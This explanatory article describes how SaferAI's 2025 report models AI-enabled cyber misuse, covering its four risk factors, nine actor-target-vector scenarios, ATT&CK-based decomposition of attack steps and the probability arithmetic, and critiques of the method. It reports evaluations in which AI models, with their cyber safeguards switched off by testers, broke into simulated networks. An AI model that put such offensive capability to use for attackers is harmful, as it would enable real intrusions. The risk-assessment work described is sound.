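# How SaferAI's 2025 Cyber Misuse Report, Co-Authored by Jakub Kryś, Builds and Decomposes Its Risk Scenarios

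## What the report set out to measure, and Jakub Kryś's part in it

In December 2025 SaferAI, a Paris non-profit that works on risk management for advanced AI, published the technical report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) with outside security specialists. It contains nine models of cyber attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind of attack, the report estimates the damage in a typical year, first for attackers who get no real help from AI and then for attackers who use AI systems of a given ability. Its aim was to measure the difference between the two. Jakub Kryś, a research scientist at SaferAI, is one of the report's 20 authors.

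### Capability thresholds and the missing estimate of harm

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish safety frameworks that say what they will do if a system turns out to be dangerous. Most rely on if-then rules. The company tests a system for a dangerous ability and adds safeguards if the system reaches a set level, called a capability threshold. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, SaferAI cites OpenAI's threshold for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

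Murray and colleagues object that nobody in this procedure estimates the harm. Without a figure for the risk, a company that adds a safeguard cannot tell how much risk it removed or show that the remainder is tolerable. The same ability can also do very different damage depending on who uses it, against whom and by what route, and two abilities that look harmless in separate tests may be dangerous in combination. Murray and colleagues here cite, among others, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*; Adam Swanda of Cisco also co-authored the SaferAI report. In its post, SaferAI adds that people can read a phrase like "meaningful assistance" in several ways, and that a company can quietly revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

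The complaint about wording is the easiest to address, because a company could tie its threshold to an exact test score without mentioning dollars. That score still wouldn't establish how much damage to expect from a system that reaches it, which is the harder problem for the frameworks.

Other industries do set limits on outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that lays out SaferAI's general method, cites American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues would like to make similar statements about AI, such as that above a certain benchmark score, one can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

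SaferAI's method still depends on capability tests. Its models take test scores as input, and Kryś and his co-authors then estimate what those scores imply for real attacks. Thresholds also still have a practical advantage, because a company can apply one today, whereas Kryś and his co-authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to model and estimate risks using "state of the art" methods. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Kryś co-wrote, the Code does not define these methods and there is no consensus on what they are. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, similarly notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might cause harm.

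### The comparison with nuclear power

SaferAI takes nuclear reactor safety as its precedent. American regulators used to argue that even the worst reactor accident would have practically no consequences, because physical barriers would stop any release of radioactive material. In 1966 experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but sufficiently improbable, which required them to estimate its probability.

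The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees on a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works or fails. Once analysts have assigned a probability to each branch, they can calculate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

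When work on the study began, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The published report drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the commission rejected part of its findings.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* still credits the study with three lasting benefits. The analysts had written down their assumptions, so reviewers could dispute specific ones. Regulators could later set numerical limits, such as less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The study also traced most of the accident risk to seemingly minor events, whereas regulators had concentrated on catastrophic failures. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such a minor event.

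That last benefit is the best reason to publish numbers one does not fully trust, because a model can get the total wrong and still correctly identify where the danger lies. But this is only one case, and SaferAI chose it knowing the outcome.

The parallel also has weak points. Classical reactor methods assume that analysts can list the ways a system may fail before it does. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly, because such systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Attackers weaken the parallel further because, unlike a reactor's valves, they respond to incentives such as profit.

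A commenter named Fabien argued under SaferAI's post that modeling contributes far more in the nuclear case than it can for cyber attacks or for loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. Kryś agreed about loss of control but was less certain about cyber, where he wrote that things are "very messy" but one can still construct plausible pathways to harm.

### Four factors, multiplied

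The methodology paper defines risk as the product of three terms: how often someone sets off a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. The cyber report splits the frequency term in two, which leaves four quantities that the authors call risk factors:

**expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

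An invented example shows how it works. A hundred criminal groups each make ten attempts a year. One attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That gives 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $10 million of damage a year. If these groups get no meaningful help from AI, the $10 million is the baseline.

If AI raises every factor by a fifth, to 120 groups, 12 attempts each, a success rate of 6% and $240,000 in damage per success, the yearly damage comes to about $20.7 million. The total more than doubles because the increases multiply. The report calls such a change uplift, whether in a single factor or in the total.

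The same example shows why they split frequency. If AI doubles the number of attacks and changes nothing else, the damage is $20 million whether 200 groups make ten attempts each or the original 100 groups make twenty. A single frequency term would not show whether AI had drawn in new attackers or made the existing ones busier, and the two probably call for different responses. Restricting access to a capable system might keep newcomers out but do little about experienced groups that use AI to save labour. The split also makes existing data easier to use.

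Simple multiplication relies on the assumption that the factors vary independently. Suppose that, in the invented example, a lucrative year and a lean year are equally likely. In the lucrative year, each success does $300,000 of damage, which encourages the groups to make 15 attempts each. In the lean year, each success does $100,000 of damage and they make five attempts each. The averages are still ten attempts and $200,000, so the formula still gives $10 million, but the true average is $12.5 million because attacks are more frequent when they do more damage. Fabien raised this sort of link between profit and attack volume, and Kryś accepted the point. He replied that statistical tools called copulas could represent the link, but experts would then have to estimate even more quantities, and the harm from poor estimates might outweigh the benefit.

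The report measures damage in US dollars because the main harm from the attacks it covers is economic, and a common unit makes it possible to compare ransomware at a small firm with sabotage of a power or water facility. Kryś and his co-authors acknowledge that cyber attacks also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and can kill, especially when the target is critical infrastructure. A dollar figure may therefore leave out what people would care about most in the infrastructure scenarios. The use of dollars is specific to cyber risk and isn't part of the general method. SaferAI's post suggests that one could count casualties for chemical or biological weapons.

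### Breaking down the probability of success

Most attacks require several things to go right, so a single guess at the probability of success would hide how likely each of them is. The report breaks that probability down using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are objectives an attacker may have at some stage. For example, Initial Access means getting into a network, and Lateral Movement means getting from one part of it to another. Each tactic includes techniques, the specific methods of achieving it.

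Security teams and AI companies widely use the ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic used version 18 to classify the AI-enabled misuse it had observed, and counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. In SaferAI's models, an attack succeeds only if the attacker succeeds at every included tactic. Rules for selecting tactics keep the number of steps manageable.

The whole procedure has six steps:

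1. The authors choose a small set of risk scenarios, each a combination of an actor, a target and a vector, which is the broad type of attack.
2. They build a model of each scenario from the four risk factors, with the probability of success divided into tactics and sometimes techniques.
3. They estimate the baseline from incident statistics, case studies and threat intelligence, and an expert reviews each model.
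4. They pick key risk indicators, measurable signs of what an AI system can do; here these are scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.
5. Experts estimate what each risk factor would be if attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, with language models standing in for the experts on most scenarios.
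6. A computer draws many random values from the estimated ranges and combines them, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to give a spread of possible yearly damage in place of a single figure.

Attackers in the baseline may have an AI system, but one too weak to solve even the easiest benchmark task in the risk models, so the baseline doesn't simply mean "before AI". Kryś and his co-authors defend this definition by noting that much of their data comes from a period before attackers had widely adopted AI.

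### Who did what

Nine of the 20 authors, including Kryś, did the work at SaferAI. The other 11 came from organisations including Cisco, RAND, the Alan Turing Institute and the Harvard Kennedy School. One version of the report lists Malcolm Murray first, as corresponding author, and Kryś fifth. The methodology paper and SaferAI's LessWrong post both cite the same report as "Barrett et al.", after Steve Barrett, who is third in that version.

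Kryś is not an author of the methodology paper. Its eight authors all worked on the cyber report too, and he is the only SaferAI author of the report who is not among them. His published part in the 2025 work was therefore to help apply the method to cyber attacks, as one member of a large team. He has since helped explain the method publicly. At BlueDot Impact's online event *Inside SaferAI*, he presented the risk modeling framework, and Henry Papadatos, SaferAI's executive director, presented the organisation's wider work. Kryś also wrote the replies to Fabien quoted above.

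The cyber report grew out of earlier studies. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray and four co-authors tried having experts translate Cybench results into risk estimates, and judged the approach promising but in need of improvement. Another companion paper compared how five safety-critical industries model risk. Researchers outside SaferAI have continued to study language models as substitute experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested panels of these models on structured risk estimation, reasoning that they would be cheap and fast enough to keep up with changing threats. Mario Fritz was also one of the cyber report's outside authors.

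Kryś is third of eleven authors on *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's scenario-based approach with a rival proposal that uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of how one event's probability depends on others, to set risk thresholds, but they don't try to settle which is better. They list what researchers would have to resolve before anyone could use either approach at scale, including how to check such models against reality and who should maintain them.

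## Choosing nine scenarios from actors, targets and types of attack

There are too many kinds of cyber attack to model them all in detail, so the first step is to choose a few. Murray and colleagues considered five features of every attack: the actor, the target, the vector, the attacker's intent and the strength of the target's defences. They kept actor, target and vector as the dimensions of a scenario. They reasoned that the defence level follows from the target, and the intent from the actor and vector together. For example, a criminal group that uses ransomware presumably wants money, while a state that copies files from a defence contractor presumably wants secrets.

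This keeps the number of combinations down, but the inference can be wrong. A state might encrypt a rival's files to cause disruption rather than to collect a ransom, and its motive would affect how often it attacks and how much damage it does. In its model of AI-enabled worms, GovAI estimates attackers' willingness separately from their capability, and the people it surveyed disagreed substantially about how willing states would be.

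### Where the three lists come from

The authors used existing classifications where they could, so that others could repeat the exercise. For actors they took a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC) from the research organisation RAND. The scale rates operations, not the people behind them, so the authors define an OC3 actor as one that carries out operations up to OC3 and no higher. GovAI uses the same scale and adds rough numbers of actors from its own small survey:

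| Level | Comparable effort | Typical actor | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100 to 1,000 |
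| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year, up to $10 million | Some leading cyber states, such as Iran and North Korea | 10 to 50 |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 |

For targets, the authors started from the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure sectors. They regrouped the sectors by how attackers can reach them, why attackers would want to, and what disruption would do. This gave four types:

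- financially attractive and data-rich targets, such as banks, hospitals and IT companies
- targets of interest to states and spies, such as defence firms, government facilities and communications
- critical infrastructure that relies heavily on industrial control systems, such as energy, water and chemicals
- logistics and national mobility, meaning transport and emergency services.

The list of attack vectors needed the most work. It began with Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 12,000 incidents of attempted AI use in cyber attacks, drawn from the records of Google's threat intelligence group and the security firm Mandiant. Their seven categories include phishing, malware and denial of service. But phishing is only one step of an attack, and a deceptive email does little harm until someone uses the resulting access to steal data or divert a payment. With the help of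 cybersecurity experts, the report therefore describes whole attacks, such as ransomware, data breaches and the sabotage of industrial controls. Another team could look up the actor levels and infrastructure sectors, but would probably choose different vectors.

### From 560 combinations to nine

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at 560. That is the product of RAND's five levels, the 16 sectors on the American list and the seven attack categories. For the cyber report, the authors matched actors with targets, then added vectors, and narrowed the results with four filters:

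- **Historical prevalence:** they favoured attacks that past data show to be common, such as ransomware against companies.
- **Realism:** they removed combinations they thought unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- **Expected uplift:** they kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a non-negligible difference to the success rate, the volume of attacks or the kind of defender an attacker can take on.
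- **Removal of duplicates:** they dropped scenarios that closely resembled others.

None of the filters has a numerical cut-off, so the outcome depends on judgment. Four cybersecurity experts with complementary backgrounds went over the list with the authors several times as it took shape. The final nine are:

| | Scenario | Actor | Target | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Social engineering and fraud through business email |
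| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Purchase of stolen credentials, then data theft and extortion |
| 3 | Initial access broker | OC2 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Phishing and malware that steals credentials |
| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Financially attractive and data-rich | Flooding a service with traffic from many machines |
| 5 | Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Financially attractive and data-rich (small enterprise) | Entry through a public-facing application, then double extortion |
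| 6 | Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Financially attractive and data-rich (large enterprise) | Entry through a public-facing application, then double extortion |
| 7 | Small infrastructure | OC4 | Critical infrastructure (small facility) | Move from office systems to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| 8 | Large infrastructure | OC4 | Critical infrastructure (large facility) | Move from office systems to industrial controls, then sabotage |
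| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | State-interest | Malware that changes its own form, and theft of data |

An initial access broker breaks into networks and sells the access to other criminals. In double extortion, attackers encrypt the victim's data and steal a copy, so they can demand money both to unlock the data and to keep the copy private.

Six of the nine scenarios concern financially attractive targets. None concerns transport or emergency services, although the authors gave those their own category. All the OC1 to OC3 attackers go after money and data, and only OC4 and OC5 attackers go after infrastructure or secrets. So if AI helps amateur phishers more than state spies, one can't tell whether the reason is the attacker's skill or the kind of target. The authors found no clear relation between skill and uplift, and they name differences in target and vector as possible reasons.

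### The two pairs

Scenarios 5 and 6 have the same actor and vector but targets of different sizes, as do scenarios 7 and 8. The report includes these pairs to look for "target uplift", where AI lets attackers who used to hit small victims go after larger, richer and possibly better-defended ones. It has no simple formula for target uplift, so it compares the number of attackers and the number of successful attacks per year at three levels of AI: the baseline, the best systems of late 2025 (the 2025 level), and a hypothetical system that solves all the benchmark tasks used (the saturated level).

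The estimates for the two ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of target uplift. AI mostly gave criminals more victims of the kind they already had. As AI improved, more groups attacked small firms, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. Successful attacks rose sharply against small firms but only modestly against large ones.

The results for the infrastructure pair were less clear. The number of attackers targeting large facilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones, especially between the 2025 level and the saturated level, which may indicate some target uplift. But successful attacks increased less against large facilities than against small ones. The report concludes that target uplift may need more direct modeling.

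I would be cautious even about the ransomware result, because the design is indirect.

The models count attackers of small and large targets separately and don't track groups that move between them, so a rise in either count could come from new attackers. The comparison also has to use size as a proxy for defence level, but large firms usually have more money as well as better security, and it can't separate the effects of the two. Human experts estimated only the small-firm scenario, and language models estimated the other three.

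### What the filters leave out

The expected-uplift filter is a reasonable use of limited effort, but it restricts what can be concluded from the results. Estimated risk was higher at the 2025 level than in the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Because the authors had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to matter, that proportion is weak evidence about cyber risk as a whole. The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large firms, are more surprising because the authors had expected AI to matter there too.

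Another problem is that filtering by historical prevalence favours attacks that people could already carry out without AI. The methodology paper also lists novelty as a reason to include a scenario, to catch attacks that AI makes possible for the first time, but the cyber report's four filters do not include it.

The arithmetic would also be hard to apply to such attacks. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline has zero actors and zero attempts, and multiplying it to account for AI still gives zero. Experts would have to propose absolute numbers with no past rate to start from. Murray and colleagues say that threats nobody has yet thought of would need a different approach altogether. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a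 recent laboratory prototype of a new kind of worm, which can learn as it spreads and which its creators kept in an isolated virtual environment.

The nine scenarios leave out even conventional worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. GovAI studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and estimates that two such attacks in 2017 caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage. It also estimates that with modest changes to the code, the worst versions could have cost around $100 billion.

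Worms also show how much the prevalence filter depends on the period one looks at. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Worms may therefore be rare today more because attackers lack the ability than because few are willing, and AI could supply that ability.

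GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the powerful exploits such worms need, given three months of full-time work. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

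GovAI treats these figures as rough guides to the order of magnitude. Each survey wave had only 17 to 21 respondents, who had read an interim version of GovAI's analysis, and the default assumption was that developers release the AI openly with no safeguards. The figures are still large enough that leaving out worms could matter more than an error in several of the scenarios SaferAI included.

### Amateurs and hard targets

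The realism filter removed scenarios in which hobbyists attack critical infrastructure, because actors at their level (OC1) are generally unable to do so. That assumption is reasonable for hobbyists without AI, but it is less safe when they have AI, and tests in late 2026 have weakened it.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has no planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol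 failed every time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND's definition of an OC1 operation allows several days and up to $1,000, so the run would be within a hobbyist's time and budget.

However, the test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could break into a real company with the released version.

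The disabled safeguards matter less in a comparison with SaferAI's models, because those models already assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. The absence of defenders matters more, since a real security team might notice an intruder and respond. Zero Energy also simulates a company network, whereas the filter's example concerns infrastructure. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* provides some evidence on infrastructure, reporting that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten tries.

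Other evidence supports the filter. GovAI argues that attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities than worms do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but that its observed capabilities did not extend to fully hardened ones. Omer Nevo, who co-wrote the SaferAI report, works at Irregular.

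Irregular's finding is hard to reconcile with the AI Security Institute's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI defines that threshold partly by the ability to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The testers may define "hardened" differently.

None of this shows that amateurs can break into power stations. But a new version of the list should probably include at least one scenario that pairs a low-skilled actor with a difficult target, even though its baseline would be close to zero and its estimates therefore weak.

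### Why the nine do not add up to total cyber risk

Someone deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know its effect on all cyber attacks together, which calls for broad scenarios. But a scenario as broad as "ransomware" would combine victims of every size with many ways of breaking in, and an expert asked for its probability of success would have no definite attack in mind. The authors therefore often narrowed a scenario while building its model, which made the numbers easier to estimate but left more attacks outside the nine scenarios.

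The access broker scenario illustrates the difficulty. A broker's work ends once the stolen credentials are on sale, when the victim has suffered little beyond the cost of removing the malware. Much of the harm comes later from the buyers, who can use the credentials in many ways. The authors modelled only their use in ransomware, and estimated that stage much more roughly than the broker's work. They suggest that future models could be chained, with the output of the broker model feeding into a ransomware model.

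Adding up the nine scenarios would therefore leave out worms, attacks on transport and most uses of stolen credentials. If researchers chained the models as suggested, a simple sum could also count the same ransomware loss twice, once for the broker and once for the buyer. Attackers can also switch between crimes, so some of the growth in one scenario may come from attackers leaving another. Scaling the sum to a world total would require knowing the nine scenarios' share of all cyber damage, which is difficult when many victims keep attacks quiet and attackers publish little about their failures. The authors say that covering much more of the risk without losing accuracy would take many more models.

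## Dividing an attack into steps that can each fail

After choosing the nine scenarios, Kryś and his co-authors had to decide how finely to divide each attack. Experts find narrow questions easier than broad ones, and a detailed model can show which part of an attack AI helps with. But in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues point out that detail can make a model less accurate. An expert estimating whether a state will get into a network can draw on how such attempts generally turn out, whatever route the attackers take. Once analysts split the question into specific routes, they leave out any route they didn't think of. Each extra step also takes more of the experts' time.

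### Attack trees, the Kill Chain and ATT&CK

The attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier described in 1999, is a common tool for dividing attacks into steps. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it show the different series of steps that could lead to it. To model ransomware against small firms, one could draw the tree for a typical firm's network and use it to represent all the others.

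Murray and colleagues decided against this. AI might help a great deal against one network and hardly at all against another, which a single example would not show. There is also little data about any particular setup. A full tree might also need more estimates than experts could supply, because success at one step can depend on what happened at several others. Describing ten yes-or-no steps that may all affect one another takes 1,023 separate probabilities. They feared that estimating so many numbers from so little evidence would cause overfitting, where a model reproduces accidents of the available data instead of general patterns.

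The report's procedure works backwards from the harm, as a fault tree does, but it uses general categories of attacker behaviour instead of a specific network.

Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, one of two well-known lists of categories for attack steps, divides an attack into seven stages. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose incident data supplied the first list of attack types, had used the Kill Chain to study the costs of attacks. They asked experts which stages take up at least 10% of an attack's total resources, called those stages bottlenecks, and measured how much AI reduced their cost.

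SaferAI chose MITRE ATT&CK because its larger set of categories can describe both a beginner's attack of a few steps and a long operation by a state. It also chose to estimate probabilities instead of costs. In the methodology paper, SaferAI argues that a probability can always be defined explicitly, whereas a cost combines money, time and knowledge, which have to be converted into a common unit. It concedes that cost may give a simpler notion of uplift.

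These are the 14 ATT&CK tactics:

| Tactic | What the attacker wants to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target |
| Resource Development | Prepare tools, accounts and equipment |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep access over time |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection |
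| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other parts of the network |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised machines |
| Exfiltration | Take data out |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data |

The order of the tactics roughly follows the course of an attack, but real attackers skip some, reorder them and repeat others. Kryś and the other authors therefore had to choose a set of tactics for each scenario.

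### Which tactics become steps

The report includes a tactic only if there is a clear way that failing at it would ruin the whole attack. The phishing model, for example, has no Lateral Movement step, because an amateur who alters an invoice in someone's inbox doesn't need to move beyond that inbox. Impact counts as a step only if it covers something the other steps do not, such as encrypting the files in a ransomware attack.

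This rule leaves out tactics that only improve an attacker's chances. That keeps the arithmetic simple, but AI could make these optional tactics easy enough for every attacker to use, and the model would have no step to account for the change.

Some of the report's models give Reconnaissance and Resource Development a 100% chance of success, because an attack can't begin until the attacker has finished both. Someone who fails at them completely never launches an attack, so the failure lowers the number of attempts instead. Doing them well raises the success rates of other steps. For instance, good research on the target makes a phishing email more convincing.

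Kryś and his co-authors also sometimes left out Defense Evasion or set its probability at 100%, to avoid counting the same failure twice. Suppose malicious code runs successfully in half of all attempts, and security software causes every failure. The Execution step then already has a probability of 50%. If an analyst added a Defense Evasion step, also at 50%, the model would give the code a 25% chance of running successfully instead of 50%.

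This solution makes it harder for a defender reading the results step by step to see where AI helps. If AI improves an attacker's research and more victims open the email as a result, the model counts the gain under Initial Access.

The authors then decide whether to split a tactic into techniques, the specific methods of achieving it. They use four rules:

- **AI relevance:** split a tactic if tests of AI ability would measure its techniques in meaningfully different ways.
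- **Core techniques only:** include only the techniques essential to the scenario, since many in the catalogue are redundant or apply only in special circumstances.
- **Good estimation:** don't split a tactic if nobody knows how the attacker would proceed. This applies especially to states, whose methods of getting in are often unknown or highly varied.
- **Potential bottleneck:** don't split a tactic that nearly always succeeds, because the extra detail would hardly change the result.

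The last rule is sound for a single step. If a step already succeeds 85% of the time, AI can raise the attack's overall chance of success by at most 18% by improving that step. But these gains compound, so if an attack had five such steps and AI made them all certain, its chance of success would more than double. SaferAI didn't ask experts to estimate AI's effect on steps with a baseline of 85% or more, so its models could leave out a gain of this kind.

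### The product rule

Each tactic in a model either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every tactic does. Writing s₁ for success at the first tactic, s₂ for success at the second and so on, with a vertical bar for "given", the probability of success is:

**P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …**

This is the product rule of probability, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent. Because any failure ends the attack, each step needs only one probability, its chance of success given that every earlier step succeeded. Ten steps therefore need ten probabilities instead of 1,023.

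An invented example shows why the conditions matter. Half of all targets are poorly defended, and an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three steps against them. The other half are well defended, and the chance at each step is only 10%. Each step therefore has an average chance of 50% across all targets, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. The true chance that the whole attack succeeds is 36.5%, because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably facing a poorly defended target and will probably get past the next step too. The correct calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step given that the earlier steps succeeded. These chances are 50%, 82% and 89%.

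The cyber report simplifies this further by asking experts to condition each step only on the one before it. Murray and colleagues say this doesn't change the overall probability, because the attack fails if any tactic fails, but that reason isn't quite enough. The shortcut is exact if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones, since success at the previous step then implies success at all the steps before it. It is also exact if, once the previous step is known to have succeeded, the earlier steps add no information about whether the next one will.

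Neither condition holds automatically, and the report says that the order of steps in the model need not match the order in the attack. Suppose in the example an expert knows the attacker can manage the second step but knows nothing about the first. This expert would put the third step at 82% instead of 89%, making the total about 34%. The error is small with three steps but grows as steps are added. With ten such steps, the shortcut would give 8% when the true figure is 17%.

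An expert who hears about an attack in progress will probably assume that everything so far has worked. If so, the shortcut does no harm. But whether experts assume this depends on how the organisers word the question.

Kryś and colleagues argue that asking for separate estimates at each level of AI ability captures some of the connection between steps, because a system able to help with one step can often help with others. They represent the whole scenario as a Bayesian network, with arrows from the benchmark score to the steps that depend on it. The rival approach that Jackson and colleagues discuss also uses such networks, but SaferAI's are deliberately sparse. They can give the probability that an attack succeeds, but not, for example, the probability of success at one tactic given success at another.

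### Combining techniques

When a tactic has several techniques, the report combines them in one of three ways. AND means the attacker needs all of them. OR means one is enough and the attacker can try each. CHOICE means one is enough but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because using it would expose the attacker or rule out the others.

Suppose there are two techniques, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4:

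| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AND, if independent | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| OR, if independent | 0.5 + 0.4 − (0.5 × 0.4) | 0.7 |
| CHOICE, if attackers split evenly | (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4) | 0.45 |

The OR calculation subtracts the cases in which both techniques would work to avoid counting them twice. For more than two techniques, it is easier to multiply their chances of failure and subtract the result from one.

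The methodology paper describes CHOICE in words, and its value depends on how attackers choose between the techniques. If they all pick the better technique, it is 0.5. If they could tell in advance which technique would work on a given target, they would succeed whenever either one would, and CHOICE would rise to the OR figure of 0.7. An AI system that gave good advice on which technique to use could therefore make attacks succeed more often without improving either technique. The cyber report lists help with planning among the effects that future work could measure better.

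The OR figure also assumes that the two techniques are independent, which they often won't be. Suppose again that half of all targets are poorly defended. The techniques work 90% and 70% of the time against those targets, but only 10% of the time each against well-defended ones. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, but OR falls from 0.7 to 0.58 because the second technique tends to fail on the same targets as the first. AND rises from 0.2 to 0.32 for the same reason. With these averages, OR can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how much the successes overlap.

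When an attacker can choose among several techniques that tend to succeed or fail together, treating them as independent overstates the danger he poses. One remedy in the methodology paper is to add the shared cause to the network, such as a node for the attacker's skill that affects several steps.

Another simplification works in the opposite direction. Models of this type normally include a "leak" term for unlisted routes. Kryś and his co-authors set it to zero, though they acknowledged that they had probably not found every route. If unlisted routes worked a tenth of the time, independently of the two listed routes, the OR figure would be 0.73 instead of 0.7.

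### Attacks that do not fit the steps

The models treat each step as either succeeding or failing, so they don't capture the effects of partial success. An intruder may get in but leave identifying traces, or copy only some of the files. The attack continues, but the traces may make it harder to avoid detection later, or the victim's recovery may cost more. Murray and colleagues use the ransomware group Cl0p as an example of how quickly crime changes. Cl0p used to encrypt files and steal copies, but now increasingly just steals copies. In a model where encryption is a necessary step, an attack that only steals files would count as a failure even if the victim paid.

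Attackers may also use a tactic several times. A state attacker might have to move between parts of a network repeatedly before it reaches the industrial controls. Experts give one probability for all the moves together, so they have to guess how many there will be and how much easier they become once the attacker has a working method. If the first of three moves succeeds 60% of the time and the other two 90% each, the combined probability is about 49%. An expert who thinks of only one move will say 60%, and one who treats all three as equally hard will say 22%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of steps to 14 makes the questions harder and may make the answers worse.

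An access broker's phishing campaign sends hundreds or thousands of emails, but the later steps of the attack concern one victim at a time. If a broker runs five campaigns a year with 1,000 emails each, and 1% of the emails lead to an infection, there will be 50 infections a year. Multiplying the 1% by the five campaigns would wrongly give one infection every 20 years. SaferAI's report avoids this error by treating the campaign-level steps, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, as certain and calculating the probability of success for individual victims.

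Dividing an attack into steps also becomes awkward when different criminals carry out different parts of it. In the access broker model, the buyer's ransomware attack appears only inside the damage estimate, so one of the four risk factors contains a second attack that the report does not divide into steps.

### Whether to divide the problem at all

Fabien Roger, the commenter in the earlier exchange with Kryś, works on empirical AI safety. He suspected that describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year would be more accurate. His main reason was that attackers and defenders react to events. He cited the link between profit and attack volume, and also pointed out that victims who lose too much money improve their defences.

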